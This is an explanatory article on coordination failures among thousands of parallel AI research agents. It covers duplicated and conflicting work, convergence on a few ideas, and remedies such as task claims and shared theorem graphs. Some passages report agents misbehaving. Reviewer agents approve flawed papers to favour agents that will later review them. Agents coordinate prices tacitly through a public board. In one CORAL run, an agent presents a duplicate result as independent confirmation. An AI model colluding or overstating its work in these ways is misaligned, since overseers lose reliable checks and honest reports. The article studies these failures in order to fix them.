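# Coordination failures among many parallel AI research agents

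## What counts as a coordination failure

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It searches, writes and executes code, reads the output, and chooses a next step. In 2026, AI laboratories began running these agents in very large groups. About 10,000 agents running at once produced the proof announced in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes a similar number working on training language models. OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* reports a parallel search through data from millions of brain cells.

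A research program is a body of connected questions under one aim and one budget. A coordination failure is a problem that arises when thousands of agents work on such a program but would not arise with one. For example, the agents can repeat each other's experiments, crowd onto one idea, or all build on the same false number. A program can lose most of its budget this way even if every agent in it is good. Carelessness and lack of ability are not coordination failures, because a single agent can have them too.

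### Copies, contexts and arrangements

An agent's context is the text it has in view, which consists of its instructions, messages, notes and earlier work. Willison (2026) puts the usual limit at around a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and notes that models often do better on benchmarks below 200,000. A large research program soon produces more text than that, so each agent works from only part of it. One agent's discovery helps another only if it enters that agent's context.

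Many of the agents in a group are usually copies, meaning they run on the same model. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) points out that two copies differ only in their contexts and their scaffolding, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. When Anthropic started 30 copies at the same moment and asked them to build a game together, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop", which 30 human programmers would be unlikely to do.

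The shared record is everything that all agents in a program can read, including notes, results, code and public messages. A fairly pure example is the archive on the research platform in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), where later agents read, cite and extend papers that a reviewer agent has accepted. The platform's private mail is outside the shared record because only the sender and recipients can see it.

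Designers mostly arrange agents in one of three ways. They can run separate agents, which never communicate, and collect the results at the end. They can appoint a lead agent that divides the task among helpers, which also keeps the lead's context from filling up. Or they can let the agents work as peers who post to a shared forum and decide among themselves who does what. A swarm is a group of agents that can exchange messages or files while working on one problem. Which failures are possible also depends on a distinction Epoch AI draws between systems that run many agents on the same task, systems that give them different subtasks, and the few in which agents also change a shared environment, such as a codebase, where one agent's action can spoil another's work.

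None of these arrangements prevents coordination failures by default. Asaria and colleagues argue that a lead agent has to know in advance which questions will prove productive, which nobody does in research, and that agents in an unorganized swarm duplicate effort and follow one another. Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) add that systems with a central planner have trouble keeping several lines of exploration going and preserving what they learned from failed ones. Both groups advocate alternative designs, and Asaria and colleagues say they have not yet compared theirs with a planner or a swarm on equal compute.

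### A definition by comparison

A research program has a coordination failure when the same agents, with the same compute, would have done better under a different arrangement of who works on what, who sees whose work and when, and who checks it.

*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives a clear software example, using a service that looks up prices in a database. One agent adds a cache, a store of recent answers that saves repeated lookups, and changes the existing update function to clear the cache whenever a price changes. A second agent, which cannot see this work, adds a bulk update that writes straight to the database. Each patch works alone, but after they are merged, the service still returns 100 when a bulk update lowers a price from 100 to 80, because the bulk update never clears the cache.

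Their measure turns this into a count. Let $F_i$ be the set of tests that fail with patch $i$ alone, and $F_{\text{blind}}$ the set that fail once both patches are in, when neither agent saw the other's work. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{blind}} = |F_{\text{blind}} \setminus \textstyle\bigcup_i F_i|$$

is the number of failures that appear only in combination. On tasks that the researchers built around 12 real functions from Django, a web framework, such failures appeared in 105 of 108 runs. A short message describing the other worker's finished change rescued 89 of 108. The message is the different arrangement, and its success is what identifies the loss as one of coordination. How often this happens in ordinary work is another matter: among 834 runs on pairs of real Django changes, which human reviewers had already accepted, only one showed any interference.

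Xia and colleagues also had to correct their first results. They had tested each individual patch only on its own task's tests but the merged patches on both tasks' tests, so a patch that broke the other task's test on its own looked like a failure caused by merging. Nearly all the apparent interference on the real changes disappeared once they ran the same tests in every condition. The same error can arise whenever a group and its members are measured differently.

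Comparisons must also account for compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) argues that beating a single query to one model does not establish collective intelligence; the comparison needs strong baselines and matched budgets. In Anthropic's search for software vulnerabilities, separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million tokens, while a swarm of 45 agents with a forum found 266 using 27 million, about four times as many tokens. Roughly half of the swarm's finds lay outside the core directories, where the separate agents had been told to stay. Inside those directories, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per vulnerability. If the goal was to find vulnerabilities anywhere, confining the separate agents to the core was a poor arrangement, and the difference in results counts as a coordination failure. If the goal was to search only the core, there is little sign of a coordination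 failure in either method.

A group can also do worse than a single agent. *ToMAS* (2026) summarizes earlier comparisons, in which the simpler system generally did better at matched cost and compute. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) measures how far two agents, each with a private view of a shared problem, fall below the upper bound for a solo agent. In a similar test, Anthropic distributed the facts relevant to a decision, such as whom to hire, among four agents. A single agent with all the facts chose the best option nearly every time. Groups of most models chose it in 17 to 36% of episodes, though groups of the strongest model, Mythos 5, reached about 85%. Putting all the material into one context is a possible arrangement, so these shortfalls are coordination failures under the definition, provided the material fits.

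The comparison also requires the rival arrangement to meet the same deadline. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, reports an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that making a swarm ten times larger helps only as much as giving one agent three to five times more tokens. But agents in a swarm run in parallel and can finish sooner, so a single agent may be too slow for a program with a deadline.

The other condition is that the rival arrangement may use only information the program could have had when it assigned the work. Otherwise every unsuccessful search would count as a coordination failure, because sending every agent straight to the idea that turned out to be right would always have done better.

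This definition does not quite match existing usage. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) summarizes the best-known classification, a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues of seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks. Annotators read the agents' transcripts and sorted the failures into fourteen modes under three headings: poor specification, "inter-agent misalignment" (agents that hold conflicting assumptions or fail to pass on information) and faulty verification. Some failures under each heading would count here too, since an ambiguous job description is part of the arrangement. But a classification based on visible faults in transcripts will miss losses that leave none, such as when forty agents run the same experiment and each produces a faultless transcript.

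### Three hard cases

Suppose 1,000 agents test ways to train a small language model. Each agent proposes a change to the training recipe, trains the model with and without it, and posts the result to the shared record. The score is the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, so lower is better. The unmodified recipe scores 3.20. Training starts from random numbers, so scores from repeated runs of the same recipe vary, with a standard deviation of about 0.02.

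The figures are invented, but the program resembles real ones. The researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Fortune (2026), imagines a swarm of agents that tunes small models and promotes the best ideas to larger scales. Prime Intellect has already had agents from 18 models compete to speed up the training of a small model.

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues in which agents plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which are refusals from an overloaded service, as a "collapse" of self-improvement. If one of the 1,000 agents posts a graph like that and nobody uses it, the program loses one agent's work, as it would if that agent were working alone. A checker might have caught the error, but checking every post uses compute, so the loss counts as a coordination failure only if checking would have taken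 fewer resources than the errors it prevented would have wasted. If twenty other agents plan their experiments around the graph, the error affects their work too.

A problem may also be too hard for any agent, in which case no arrangement helps, but this is difficult to establish. Anthropic asked swarms to build a fantasy game under three sets of instructions, which told agents to form their own teams, fill prescribed roles, or take assignments from one agent acting as chief executive. All the games were bad, and Anthropic attributes this to the models' poor taste. That explanation is reasonable, but three sets of instructions are a small sample of possible arrangements. Finding a better arrangement would prove that there was a coordination failure, which becomes less likely but is not ruled out as more arrangements fail.

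Finally, two agents may run the same experiment on purpose. Averaging $n$ runs shrinks the random error in a measured loss from $\sigma$ to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. With $\sigma = 0.02$, a second run cuts the error from 0.020 to about 0.014, which may well be enough to tell whether an improvement is real. A fortieth run cuts it by only about 0.00004. Deliberate replication is therefore good coordination until the program has a better use for the next run.

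### Six ways for one program to fail

Work is duplicated when forty of the agents test the same longer warm-up without knowing about one another. Warm-up is the opening stretch of training, in which the model's adjustments gradually grow larger. A task list on which agents claim an experiment before starting it would prevent most of this duplication. DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University, reports that agents also duplicated work in the first attempts to have them write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer can check. Anthropic credits a shared graph of theorem statements, from which agents chose what to prove next, with helping many of them work in parallel.

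A task list would not stop 700 agents from studying warm-up in 700 slightly different versions, because no two entries on the list would be the same. Each run adds some information, but less than a first look at the data mixture or the model's architecture would have. The remedy for this crowding is to assign directions, as OpenAI did when it gave different groups of agents different versions of the Navier–Stokes question. Just letting agents talk to each other may not help, and can make the crowding worse. In controlled trials that Maier describes, agents that saw each other's scores crowded around an early leader.

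Suppose next that the agents spread out well but all reason badly about statistics. An agent tests a change that truly lowers the loss by 0.01, with two runs of each recipe. The standard error of the difference is 0.02, twice the effect, so the test will probably find nothing significant, and the agent reports that the change does not work. Other agents make the same mistake about other changes, without having read each other's reports. In the experiment with 936 agents, the agents treated a non-significant result as proof of no effect in 68% of 552 abstracts with null results.

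Using a different model for some of the agents could remove the loss, if that model makes different errors. This stretches the definition a little, since it replaces agents instead of only rearranging them, but it still counts because the replacements need not be any better individually. Suppose each agent is wrong on one question in ten. If two copies of one model err on the same questions, they are both wrong on one in ten, and comparing their answers won't reveal the errors. If two different models err independently, they are both wrong on only one question in a hundred, and most errors show up as disagreements. Changing models would not fix a mistake that all current models share. Misreading null results may be one, since people do it too.

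A single wrong baseline can look the same from outside, because hundreds of agents are again wrong in the same way, but the error has one source. Suppose an early agent measures the unmodified recipe with a faulty script and posts a loss of 3.25 when the true value is 3.20. Every later agent takes the figure from the shared record, so a change that reaches 3.23 looks like progress when it does harm. Cutting the agents off from each other would distinguish the two cases, because the bad statistics would persist and the bad baseline would disappear. The remedy is therefore to share less, or at least to have several agents measure the baseline themselves before they look at the record. In the population that Asaria and colleagues run, one laboratory measured the baseline for itself when it rebuilt another's training pipeline, and its result was well away from the earlier one. However, agents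 that share less will also duplicate more work.

Reviewers may miss these errors if they are copies of the agents that wrote the paper. They may read "no significant difference, therefore no effect" and find nothing wrong with it. Adding more reviewers of the same kind hardly helps, because they share the same blind spot. An outside check would help, such as a script that recomputes the statistics, a reviewer running on another model, or a person.

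But a reviewer can also see the flaw and approve the paper anyway, because its author will soon be reviewing the reviewer's own paper. This is collusion, in which agents act jointly for an end that conflicts with the purpose they were given. Making the reviewer better at finding flaws does not fix this, because it has already seen the flaw. Separating the roles so that no agent judges the work of an agent that may later judge its own might fix it. Asaria and colleagues go further and allow no messages between their "skeptics", the agents that try to refute results, and the agents whose work they check. Even that closes only the direct channel. In Anthropic's pricing experiments, agents that could not message each other still matched prices to the penny through a public listings board.

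## Duplicated and conflicting work

Repeating an experiment is useful replication if someone planned the repeat, the second agent worked independently of the first, and someone compares the two results. Without a plan, nobody has weighed the second run against trying something new. An agent that reuses the first one's script will reproduce any mistake in it, and if nobody compares the results, nobody learns whether they agree. A repeat that falls short in these ways is wasteful duplication. The distinction is not always clear, since an accidental repeat may happen to be independent, and someone may notice that it agrees with the first.

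The value of an accidental repeat depends on the kind of work. Measuring a noisy training loss again narrows the error a bit even if nobody planned the repeat, but a second proof of a lemma adds almost no confidence once Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, has accepted the first. It can make sense to put several agents on a hard task that nobody has solved yet, though someone should make that decision deliberately. If each agent has an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of ten will succeed about 65% of the time.

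### How agents come to repeat each other

Agents often duplicate work because their choices of task are slow to appear in the shared record. An agent reads the record, picks a task that looks open, and starts work. The other agents learn of its choice only when it posts something, which may not happen until it has finished. Any agent that reads the record in the meantime sees the same open tasks, and if it is a copy of the first agent, it will probably rank them in the same order. Suppose 1,000 agents each spend an hour on a task, and each agent's choice appears in the record two minutes after the agent reads it. About 17 agents start a new task every minute, so about 33 others will read the record before any given choice appears.

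*Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji et al., 2026) traces one such case of duplicated work through the logs of CORAL, a framework in which parallel agents choose their own experiments and share their attempts and notes. Four agents were rewriting libexpat, a C library for reading XML files, in assembly language, and an automatic evaluator scored each attempt. Agent A raised the best score to 8.42, and agent B adopted A's version as its starting point. Both then decided to make the program reject duplicate attribute names. A submitted this change and scored 8.74. Two minutes later B submitted a nearly identical change, including a helper function with the same name, and also scored 8.74. B had read the log of attempts only at the start of its session, before A's submission.

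Both agents noticed the overlap. B filed its result as an independent confirmation, although the evaluator had already tested almost the same code. Both then picked the same next feature, a check on reserved prefixes, and this time B posted a note claiming it. A had last read the notes before B posted the note, so it built the feature too, and both versions scored 9.79. The episode took 13 minutes. CORAL compares each attempt with the version it started from, so it marked both of B's repeats as improvements, which hid the wasted work.

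Agents also repeat work because they lose track of what they or others have finished. When a result drops out of an agent's context, the task looks unfinished to that agent. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes a related fault in coding systems where a main agent delegates to helpers. A replacement helper inherits none of its predecessor's progress, so it may redo the same work.

Keeping the whole conversation does not solve the problem either. In a CORAL run on GPU code, the last improvement came after 231 million tokens of a one-billion-token budget. After a restart, each agent resumed the conversation in which it had already declared its solution optimal. Agents made no tool calls in 98% of the final 1,500 sessions.

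### How many tasks a group covers

Suppose $N$ agents each choose one task without seeing the others' choices, and each picks task $i$ with probability $p_i$. One agent passes over task $i$ with probability $1 - p_i$, so all of them do with probability $(1 - p_i)^N$. Adding up, over all tasks, the chance that at least one agent picks each gives

$$E[\text{distinct tasks}] = \sum_i \left[1 - (1 - p_i)^N\right].$$

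Suppose there are 1,000 agents and 1,000 tasks. If each agent is equally likely to choose any task, every $p_i$ is 0.001, and the formula gives $1000 \times (1 - 0.999^{1000})$, or about 632 tasks covered on average. The other 368 or so get no attention solely because the agents don't know what the others have chosen, and about 368 fewer agents could have covered the same 632 tasks.

Now suppose that 90% of choices fall on ten favourites, 9% on each. About 90 agents choose each favourite, so all ten are covered. The other 990 tasks share the remaining 10% of choices, so a given agent picks any one of them with a probability of about 0.0001. The group covers about 95 of these, for a total of about 105 tasks. With the same preferences, it would take 10,000 agents to cover about 640 tasks, roughly as many as 1,000 agents would cover without favourites.

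The $p_i$ have to be the agents' preferences on this occasion, given the record they have all just read. Averages over many runs would overstate the coverage, because the favourites change from run to run and averaging makes the preferences look more evenly spread.

Real agents can overlap more than in the second case. In Zhang and colleagues' system, an agent called the Advisor reads the results so far and gives each of three workers a different experiment. To see what these assignments contribute, they had the Advisor write proposals for libexpat but withheld them from the workers. In one round, the Advisor proposed three different features, but all three workers built the same one, starting from the same code, and none of them improved the score. Workers in the other two runs also converged on a single feature.

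Without the Advisor's assignments, the average gain over the next 100 million tokens fell by 84% from one saved starting point and by 53% from another. On a second task, speeding up a piece of low-level code, it fell by 11% and 46%. Each figure is an average of three runs on a system that the researchers built, and they caution that the logs do not show how much of the lost progress was due to duplication. Still, the Advisor used less than 0.6% of the tokens, so even the smallest of these effects would justify its use.

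### Two computer-checked proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive integers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ for any integer $n$ greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Formalizing the proof means writing out every step in Lean, including the many that human readers take for granted.

Anthropic's first attempts to have agents do this failed. The agents had some early success, but Anthropic reports that they soon lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab, whose researchers helped build the replacement system, attributes these problems and the duplicated work to the lack of a shared graph. The failed attempts still supplied about 7% of the lines in the final proof, excluding boilerplate.

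The project then moved to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of theorem statements. Each "card" holds one statement and, once an agent has proved it, the proof. Links connect a statement to the smaller ones it depends on. Any agent can split a hard statement into pieces, and others can ask for unproved pieces that are ready to work on, so no agent has to hold the whole project in its context. Statements and proofs are in separate files, so many agents can work without editing the same file. Each statement also has a plain-language description, so agents can search for an existing result before trying to prove it.

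The successful run lasted from 7 to 17 August 2026. Agents had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day and more than 10,000 by the sixth. They learned of new results quickly through the graph. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the platform marked a major theorem of Mazur's as proved one evening, and within four minutes three agents had separately noted this in their reasoning.

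A graph like this is useful only if its statements are true, because nobody can prove a false one. Other agents usually checked that a statement was true before work on it began, and they caught several false ones. They also corrected time estimates. One agent found that a lemma labelled as a few days' work needed a theorem of Ribet's, which the project had estimated would take months.

It is hard to estimate how much duplication remained. Agents proved about 30,300 theorems on the platform, and the final proof uses 29,511, so only about 3% went unused. But this figure excludes failed attempts and repeats inside the proof files, which contain about 533,000 smaller lemmas that an agent searching the cards would probably not find.

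In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) described a second run, with 1,000 agents and without Prove2Me. A lead agent divided the problem among 999 helpers, which used an ordinary SQL database to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work.

| | August run | 1,000-agent run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | One lead, 999 helpers |
| Model | Internal research model, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
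| Starting material | The theorem, Lean's main library and two earlier public projects | 60 statements, a one-sentence sketch of the route, definitions, Lean's main library and 47 proved lemmas from the August run |
| Coordination | Prove2Me's graph | Shared database and a lead agent |
| Human direction | Occasional comments on priorities | None, apart from automatic reminders of the time left |
| Time | About 11 days | 28.7 hours |
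| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lean code | About 13 million lines | About 1.9 million lines |

The second team finished about nine times sooner, but this is weak evidence about the effect of adding agents, partly because the model was different. The 47 lemmas also saved work directly, and the 60 statements may have saved more, because finding true and useful intermediate statements is a large part of such a project. Those statements also amount to a coarse version of the graph, so the run does not show that agents can work without one. The second team's thousand agents ran for 28.7 hours, a total of 28,700 agent-hours. That is more than even 99 agents would have used in 11 days, though many of the helpers may have spent much of that time waiting.

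A fair test would use the same model and lemmas and vary only the number of agents or how they coordinate. The switch to Prove2Me in August comes closest, but it brought faster compilation and better search along with the graph.

### When the work will not divide

Both proofs broke into pieces that agents could do separately, but Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran into a task that did not. His *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents worked for two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000, to write a compiler, a program that turns C code into machine instructions. An agent claimed a task by writing a small file with the task's name into a shared folder. If two agents tried to create the same file, the version-control system, Git, forced the second to choose a different task.

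This worked while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, since each agent could take a different one. Then the agents began compiling the Linux kernel, which is in effect one enormous test. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents were no better than one.

Carlini fixed this by changing the test. A new script compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then failed to run, the fault was in the files the agents' compiler had handled. Agents could now work in parallel again, because they encountered different bugs in different files. Having agents claim tasks would not have achieved this, because before the script there was only one task to claim.

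### Changes that do not fit together

Overwriting is the simplest kind of conflict. Agents can also each do a different task correctly but produce results that fail when combined, as in the pricing example from Xia and colleagues.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks, built from 12 open-source libraries, in which two agents each add a different feature to the same code. The researchers wrote joint solutions to show that the features are compatible, but the separate reference solutions conflict in 77% of tasks. Each agent works on its own copy of the code and can message the other at any time. Afterwards a program merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. Pairs of agents on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25% of tasks, about half the rate of a single agent writing both features. The paper's abstract reports a smaller average drop of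 30%, which includes weaker models that did badly even alone.

On a subset of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Part of this decline would occur even if adding agents caused no extra interference, assuming each extra agent adds a feature that must also pass. If each feature passed independently at about 83%, the rate implied by the two-agent result, success would fall to 57% with three agents and 47% with four. The observed rates are well below that, so agents do seem to interfere with each other more as their number grows, but by less than the raw drop suggests.

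Messages between agents reduced merge conflicts but did not significantly raise the success rate. Agents were fairly good at agreeing on who would edit which lines. Those that sent a plan in their first turn had conflicts in 29% of runs, compared with 51% for the rest. They were worse at agreeing on what the code should do. For example, one pair agreed on line numbers but never discussed the values their functions would use.

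Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failures and attributed 26% to poor communication, such as unanswered questions. In another 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. In the largest group, 42%, an agent had heard its partner's plan but carried on as if the partner's code would not exist. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes an agent warning its partner that adding a certain section would cause a merge conflict, and the partner replying that it would add the complete section.

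Those models date from 2025, but newer ones have the same trouble. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao et al., 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 155 pairs of requests. In 70 "complementary" pairs, the two pieces of code must agree on an interface; for example, a function must not return a list if the code that calls it expects a dictionary. A single agent with both requests solved 86% of these, and two agents unaware of each other solved 57%. In the other 85 pairs, called "contradictory", both requests change the same code in ways that clash unless the code is designed for both. Success on these fell from 62% with one agent to 16% with two. Telling each agent that the other existed made no significant difference, and letting them talk recovered only a small part of the loss. The agents mostly discussed the right things, but they read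 messages late or not at all, or agreed on a design and then did not follow it.

Both benchmarks select for conflicts. Mediratta and colleagues kept a contradictory pair only if its two reference solutions failed when merged, so the 16% applies only when a collision is certain. Collisions may be rare among ordinary changes. Xia and colleagues found one in 834 runs. However, the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of changes. A thousand changes make nearly 500,000 pairs, and if one in 834 interfered, there would be about 600 conflicts. Conflicts that are rare for any given pair can therefore still be common in a swarm, although this rate rests on a single case and most pairs in a large program would be unrelated.

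Agents can avoid conflicts by staying out of each other's files. In Anthropic's 12-hour game-building runs, swarms of agents proposed code changes as pull requests, which take effect only once merged. Swarms of 80 agents on two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively but merged few of them. Many conflicted with one another, and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but the typical agent wrote nearly all the code in the files it worked on. Only Sonnet 5 had both a high merge rate and a good deal of work on shared files.

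Anthropic treats this separation as hardly working together at all, which may be too harsh. Human programmers also divide code into parts with clear owners, and for good reason. But when agents work in separate files, two of them can write the same function without any conflict to alert them. Carlini found that code from language models often reimplements something that already exists, and gave one agent the job of merging the copies. Since all the games were poor, we can't tell from the experiment which way of working gives a better product.

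Better coordination may lower costs before it improves the product. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) reports that when the coding company Cursor had an older and a newer swarm build the database program SQLite from scratch, the better-coordinated one reached similar quality at a fraction of the cost.

### What the standard classification counts

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) reports how common each of 14 failure modes is. The most common is step repetition (15.7%), in which a system needlessly redoes a step. The next most common are actions that do not match the agent's stated reasoning (13.2%) and failure to recognize that the task is complete (12.4%). No mode covers two agents independently doing the same job at the same time, probably because most of the systems studied were small teams with fixed roles.

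Sources cite different figures from this study. *Beyond the Leaderboard* and *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) both describe a version based on a little over 200 cases, and the latter gives shares of 41.8% for specification and design, 36.9% for misalignment between agents and 21.3% for verification. The current version covers 1,642 transcripts, and the individual failure modes in these categories add up to 44.2%, 32.4% and 23.5%. These totals sum to about 100%, so they are shares of all the failures found, not of the runs that failed. A language model assigned most of the labels after the researchers checked it against human experts. The agents ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the percentages are a poor guide to the agent swarms of 2026.

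### What task claims can fix

An agent's claim on a task prevents a second agent from starting the same task only if the second agent cannot miss the claim. Agent B's note in the CORAL run failed because agent A had to reread the notes to find it. Carlini's files worked better because Git automatically rejected the second claim, and a database can do the same.

Locks that let only one agent work on a task at a time don't stop another agent from repeating the task after it is finished and the lock is released. In *Before the Pull Request*, Sarkar (2026) simulated 32 agents drawing on a fixed pool of tasks. With no coordination, 78% of completed work repeated something already done. Locks alone reduced this to 64%, and adding a record of finished tasks reduced it to zero. The zero follows largely from the design, since the simulated agents were simple scripts that always obeyed the record.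 Sarkar also built the tool being tested. The 64% is more informative because it shows how little locks help on their own.

Sarkar concludes that agents need both the record and the locks, but did not test the record alone. The coverage formula gives a rough estimate of what would happen. If 1,000 agents each choose uniformly at random among 1,000 tasks, all finish together, and then choose again among the tasks that remain, about 368 tasks are left after the first round, 24 after the second, and almost certainly none after the third. The record eventually stops the repetition, but the agents use 3,000 runs to finish 1,000 tasks. If they had claimed tasks before starting, they would have finished in one round of 1,000 runs.

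Claims also fail when two agents describe the same bug in different words, because each agent gets a lock on it. An agent that crashes can leave its task locked, so Sarkar's claims expire unless the agent renews them. If they expire too soon, a second agent starts while the first is still working, and if they last too long, a crashed agent's task sits idle.

Claiming tasks also doesn't help when the tasks are separate but their results interact. In CooperBench, the agents in each pair had different features to write from the start, and three in four pairs still failed. They lacked reliable information about each other's code, such as the exact form of a function that both would use. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents paste such details into their messages, where a partner can check them, and test the combined code before declaring it safe.

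A strict rule of one agent per task would also prevent replication. The simplest fix is to set how many agents can take each task. For example, a lemma that Lean will check could have one agent, while a baseline measurement that hundreds of later experiments will depend on could have five.

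## Convergence on the same few ideas

Convergence means that a group of agents tries too few different ideas. A rule of one agent per task keeps agents from doing the same job twice, but it doesn't prevent convergence. The 700 agents studying versions of warm-up, for example, would all have obeyed the rule.

Agents can converge without being wrong about anything. Suppose they all judge warm-up to be the most promising idea, and the evidence supports them. That is a good reason to give warm-up the most agents, but not necessarily all of them. The group has converged too far if moving one agent from the popular idea to a neglected one would raise the program's chance of success. Convergence may be justified if the evidence for the popular idea is overwhelming, or if the idea needs many agents to work at all.

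### Why some should work on the less likely idea

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asked how a scientific community should distribute its members among rival theories and methods. One of his examples is continental drift. Alfred Wegener had proposed that the continents move, but in the 1920s and 1930s geophysicists seemed to have shown that no available force could move them. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory anyway. Kitcher argues that geology was better off for this, even if du Toit's choice was unreasonable on the evidence of the time. For someone who wants the truth, pursuing the less likely theory makes sense only if others in the community are pursuing the likelier one.

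In Kitcher's main example, which is invented, chemists want to know the structure of a molecule and can either use X-ray crystallography or build physical models and guess. Everyone agrees that crystallography is more likely to succeed, so everyone uses it, but only model-building would have worked.

To calculate the best split, Kitcher supposes that a method's chance of success with $n$ workers is

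$$p(n) = p\,(1 - e^{-kn}),$$

where $p$ is the most that any amount of work could achieve and $k$ is how quickly extra workers help. Suppose there are ten agents, $k$ is 0.3, and $p$ is 0.5 for crystallography and 0.3 for model-building. Following Kitcher, assume also that at most one of the methods can work, so that their chances simply add up.

| Agents on crystallography | Agents on model-building | Chance that the group succeeds |
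|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 47.5% |
| 9 | 1 | 54.4% |
| 7 | 3 | 61.7% |
| 6 | 4 | 62.7% |
| 5 | 5 | 62.1% |

If every agent picks the method more likely to succeed, the group does about 15 percentage points worse than it could. The tenth crystallographer adds less than one point, because the other nine have nearly exhausted the method, while the first model-builder adds almost eight.

In general, the best number of workers for the likelier method is $(kN + \ln p_1 - \ln p_2)/2k$, where $N$ is the size of the group. In this example, that number is 5.9. The whole group should work on the likelier method only if $p_1/p_2$ is at least $e^{kN}$, which is about 20 for ten agents and about 400 for twenty. Crowding is therefore harder to justify in larger groups, at least when extra workers help less and less.

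Some methods achieve almost nothing until enough people work on them. Kitcher shows that a group too small to exploit even one such method should put everyone on the better one. A large group should split between the methods, but it can get stuck because one person switching from the popular method isn't enough to make the other worthwhile. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who moves a whole team at once. For AI agents, this would mean assigning research directions to groups rather than to individual agents.

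### Credit as a reason to spread out

Kitcher then considers what might lead selfish scientists to split between the two methods on their own. Suppose the discoverer of the structure wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of being the discoverer. With all ten chemists on crystallography, each has a 4.8% chance of winning. One who switches to model-building has a 7.8% chance. Others follow until seven are on crystallography and three are building models, at which point nobody gains by switching. The table shows that this split's chance of success is within about one percentage point of the best.

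Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, uses similar reasoning to explain why science gives credit to whoever makes a discovery first and little to anyone else. A second discovery benefits society very little, and Strevens argues that the rule is well suited to distributing researchers efficiently in such cases. In practice, losers get more credit than the rule suggests. Stein (2021) found that teams that lost a race to a discovery were only 2.5% less likely to publish and received 20% fewer citations. If losers keep most of the credit, scientists have less reason to avoid a crowded problem.

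Kitcher's chemists also know each method's chances before they choose. In the simulation in Weisberg and Muldoon's *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009), scientists have to find out by exploring. (They had already argued, according to *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a summary of their project, that small changes to two of the earlier models' assumptions lead to qualitatively different behaviour.) Each square of a 101-by-101 grid represents a way of approaching a topic. Most approaches are worthless, and the valuable ones are clustered on two hills. "Controls" ignore what others have done, "followers" prefer squares that others have found valuable, and "mavericks" avoid squares that others have visited.

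Ten controls found both peaks in 95 of 100 runs, while ten followers never found both. Mavericks did far better than either group. Adding mavericks to a group of followers also seemed to make the followers more productive, which suggested that a research community needs both types of researcher.

*Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, 2015) traced much of this to programming errors in the code. A follower was supposed to move to a visited square only if it was more valuable than the current one, but the program also accepted squares of equal value. On flat ground, followers therefore stepped back onto their own trail and moved back and forth between two squares forever. After Alexander and colleagues corrected this, mavericks no longer helped followers. A hundred followers explored 23% of the valuable squares by themselves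 and 21% alongside 50 mavericks. The mavericks still explored a good deal themselves.

Alexander and colleagues also distinguish two meanings of dividing intellectual labour. Scientists can work on different projects, or they can choose projects in different ways. Kitcher's argument requires only the first. This matters for copies of one model, which can be hard to make think differently but are easy to assign to different projects. In another of the simulations, every scientist followed the same rule, which included turning away from colleagues who came too close. In populations of more than 30, mavericks were no longer better than these identical scientists at finding both peaks, although the identical scientists also got occasional hints about where the nearest peak was.

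Whether different temperaments also help depends on the model. *The epistemic division of labor revisited* (Thoma, 2015) finds that mixing explorers and followers helps in another simulated landscape, with one restriction. Alexander and colleagues conclude that the benefit depends on features of the landscape that researchers may have no way of knowing.

### What copies of one model lack

Few of the motives that lead human scientists to pursue different methods apply to copies. An agent usually has no career and wins no prizes. Kitcher also mentions perseverance, personal investment and national loyalty, but an agent that has just started work has not invested years in an unfashionable method. Copies with similar contexts will also tend to rank methods in the same order, while people disagree about which is more likely to succeed. Asaria and colleagues cite a study in which only about 5%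 of 4,000 research ideas from language models were not duplicates.

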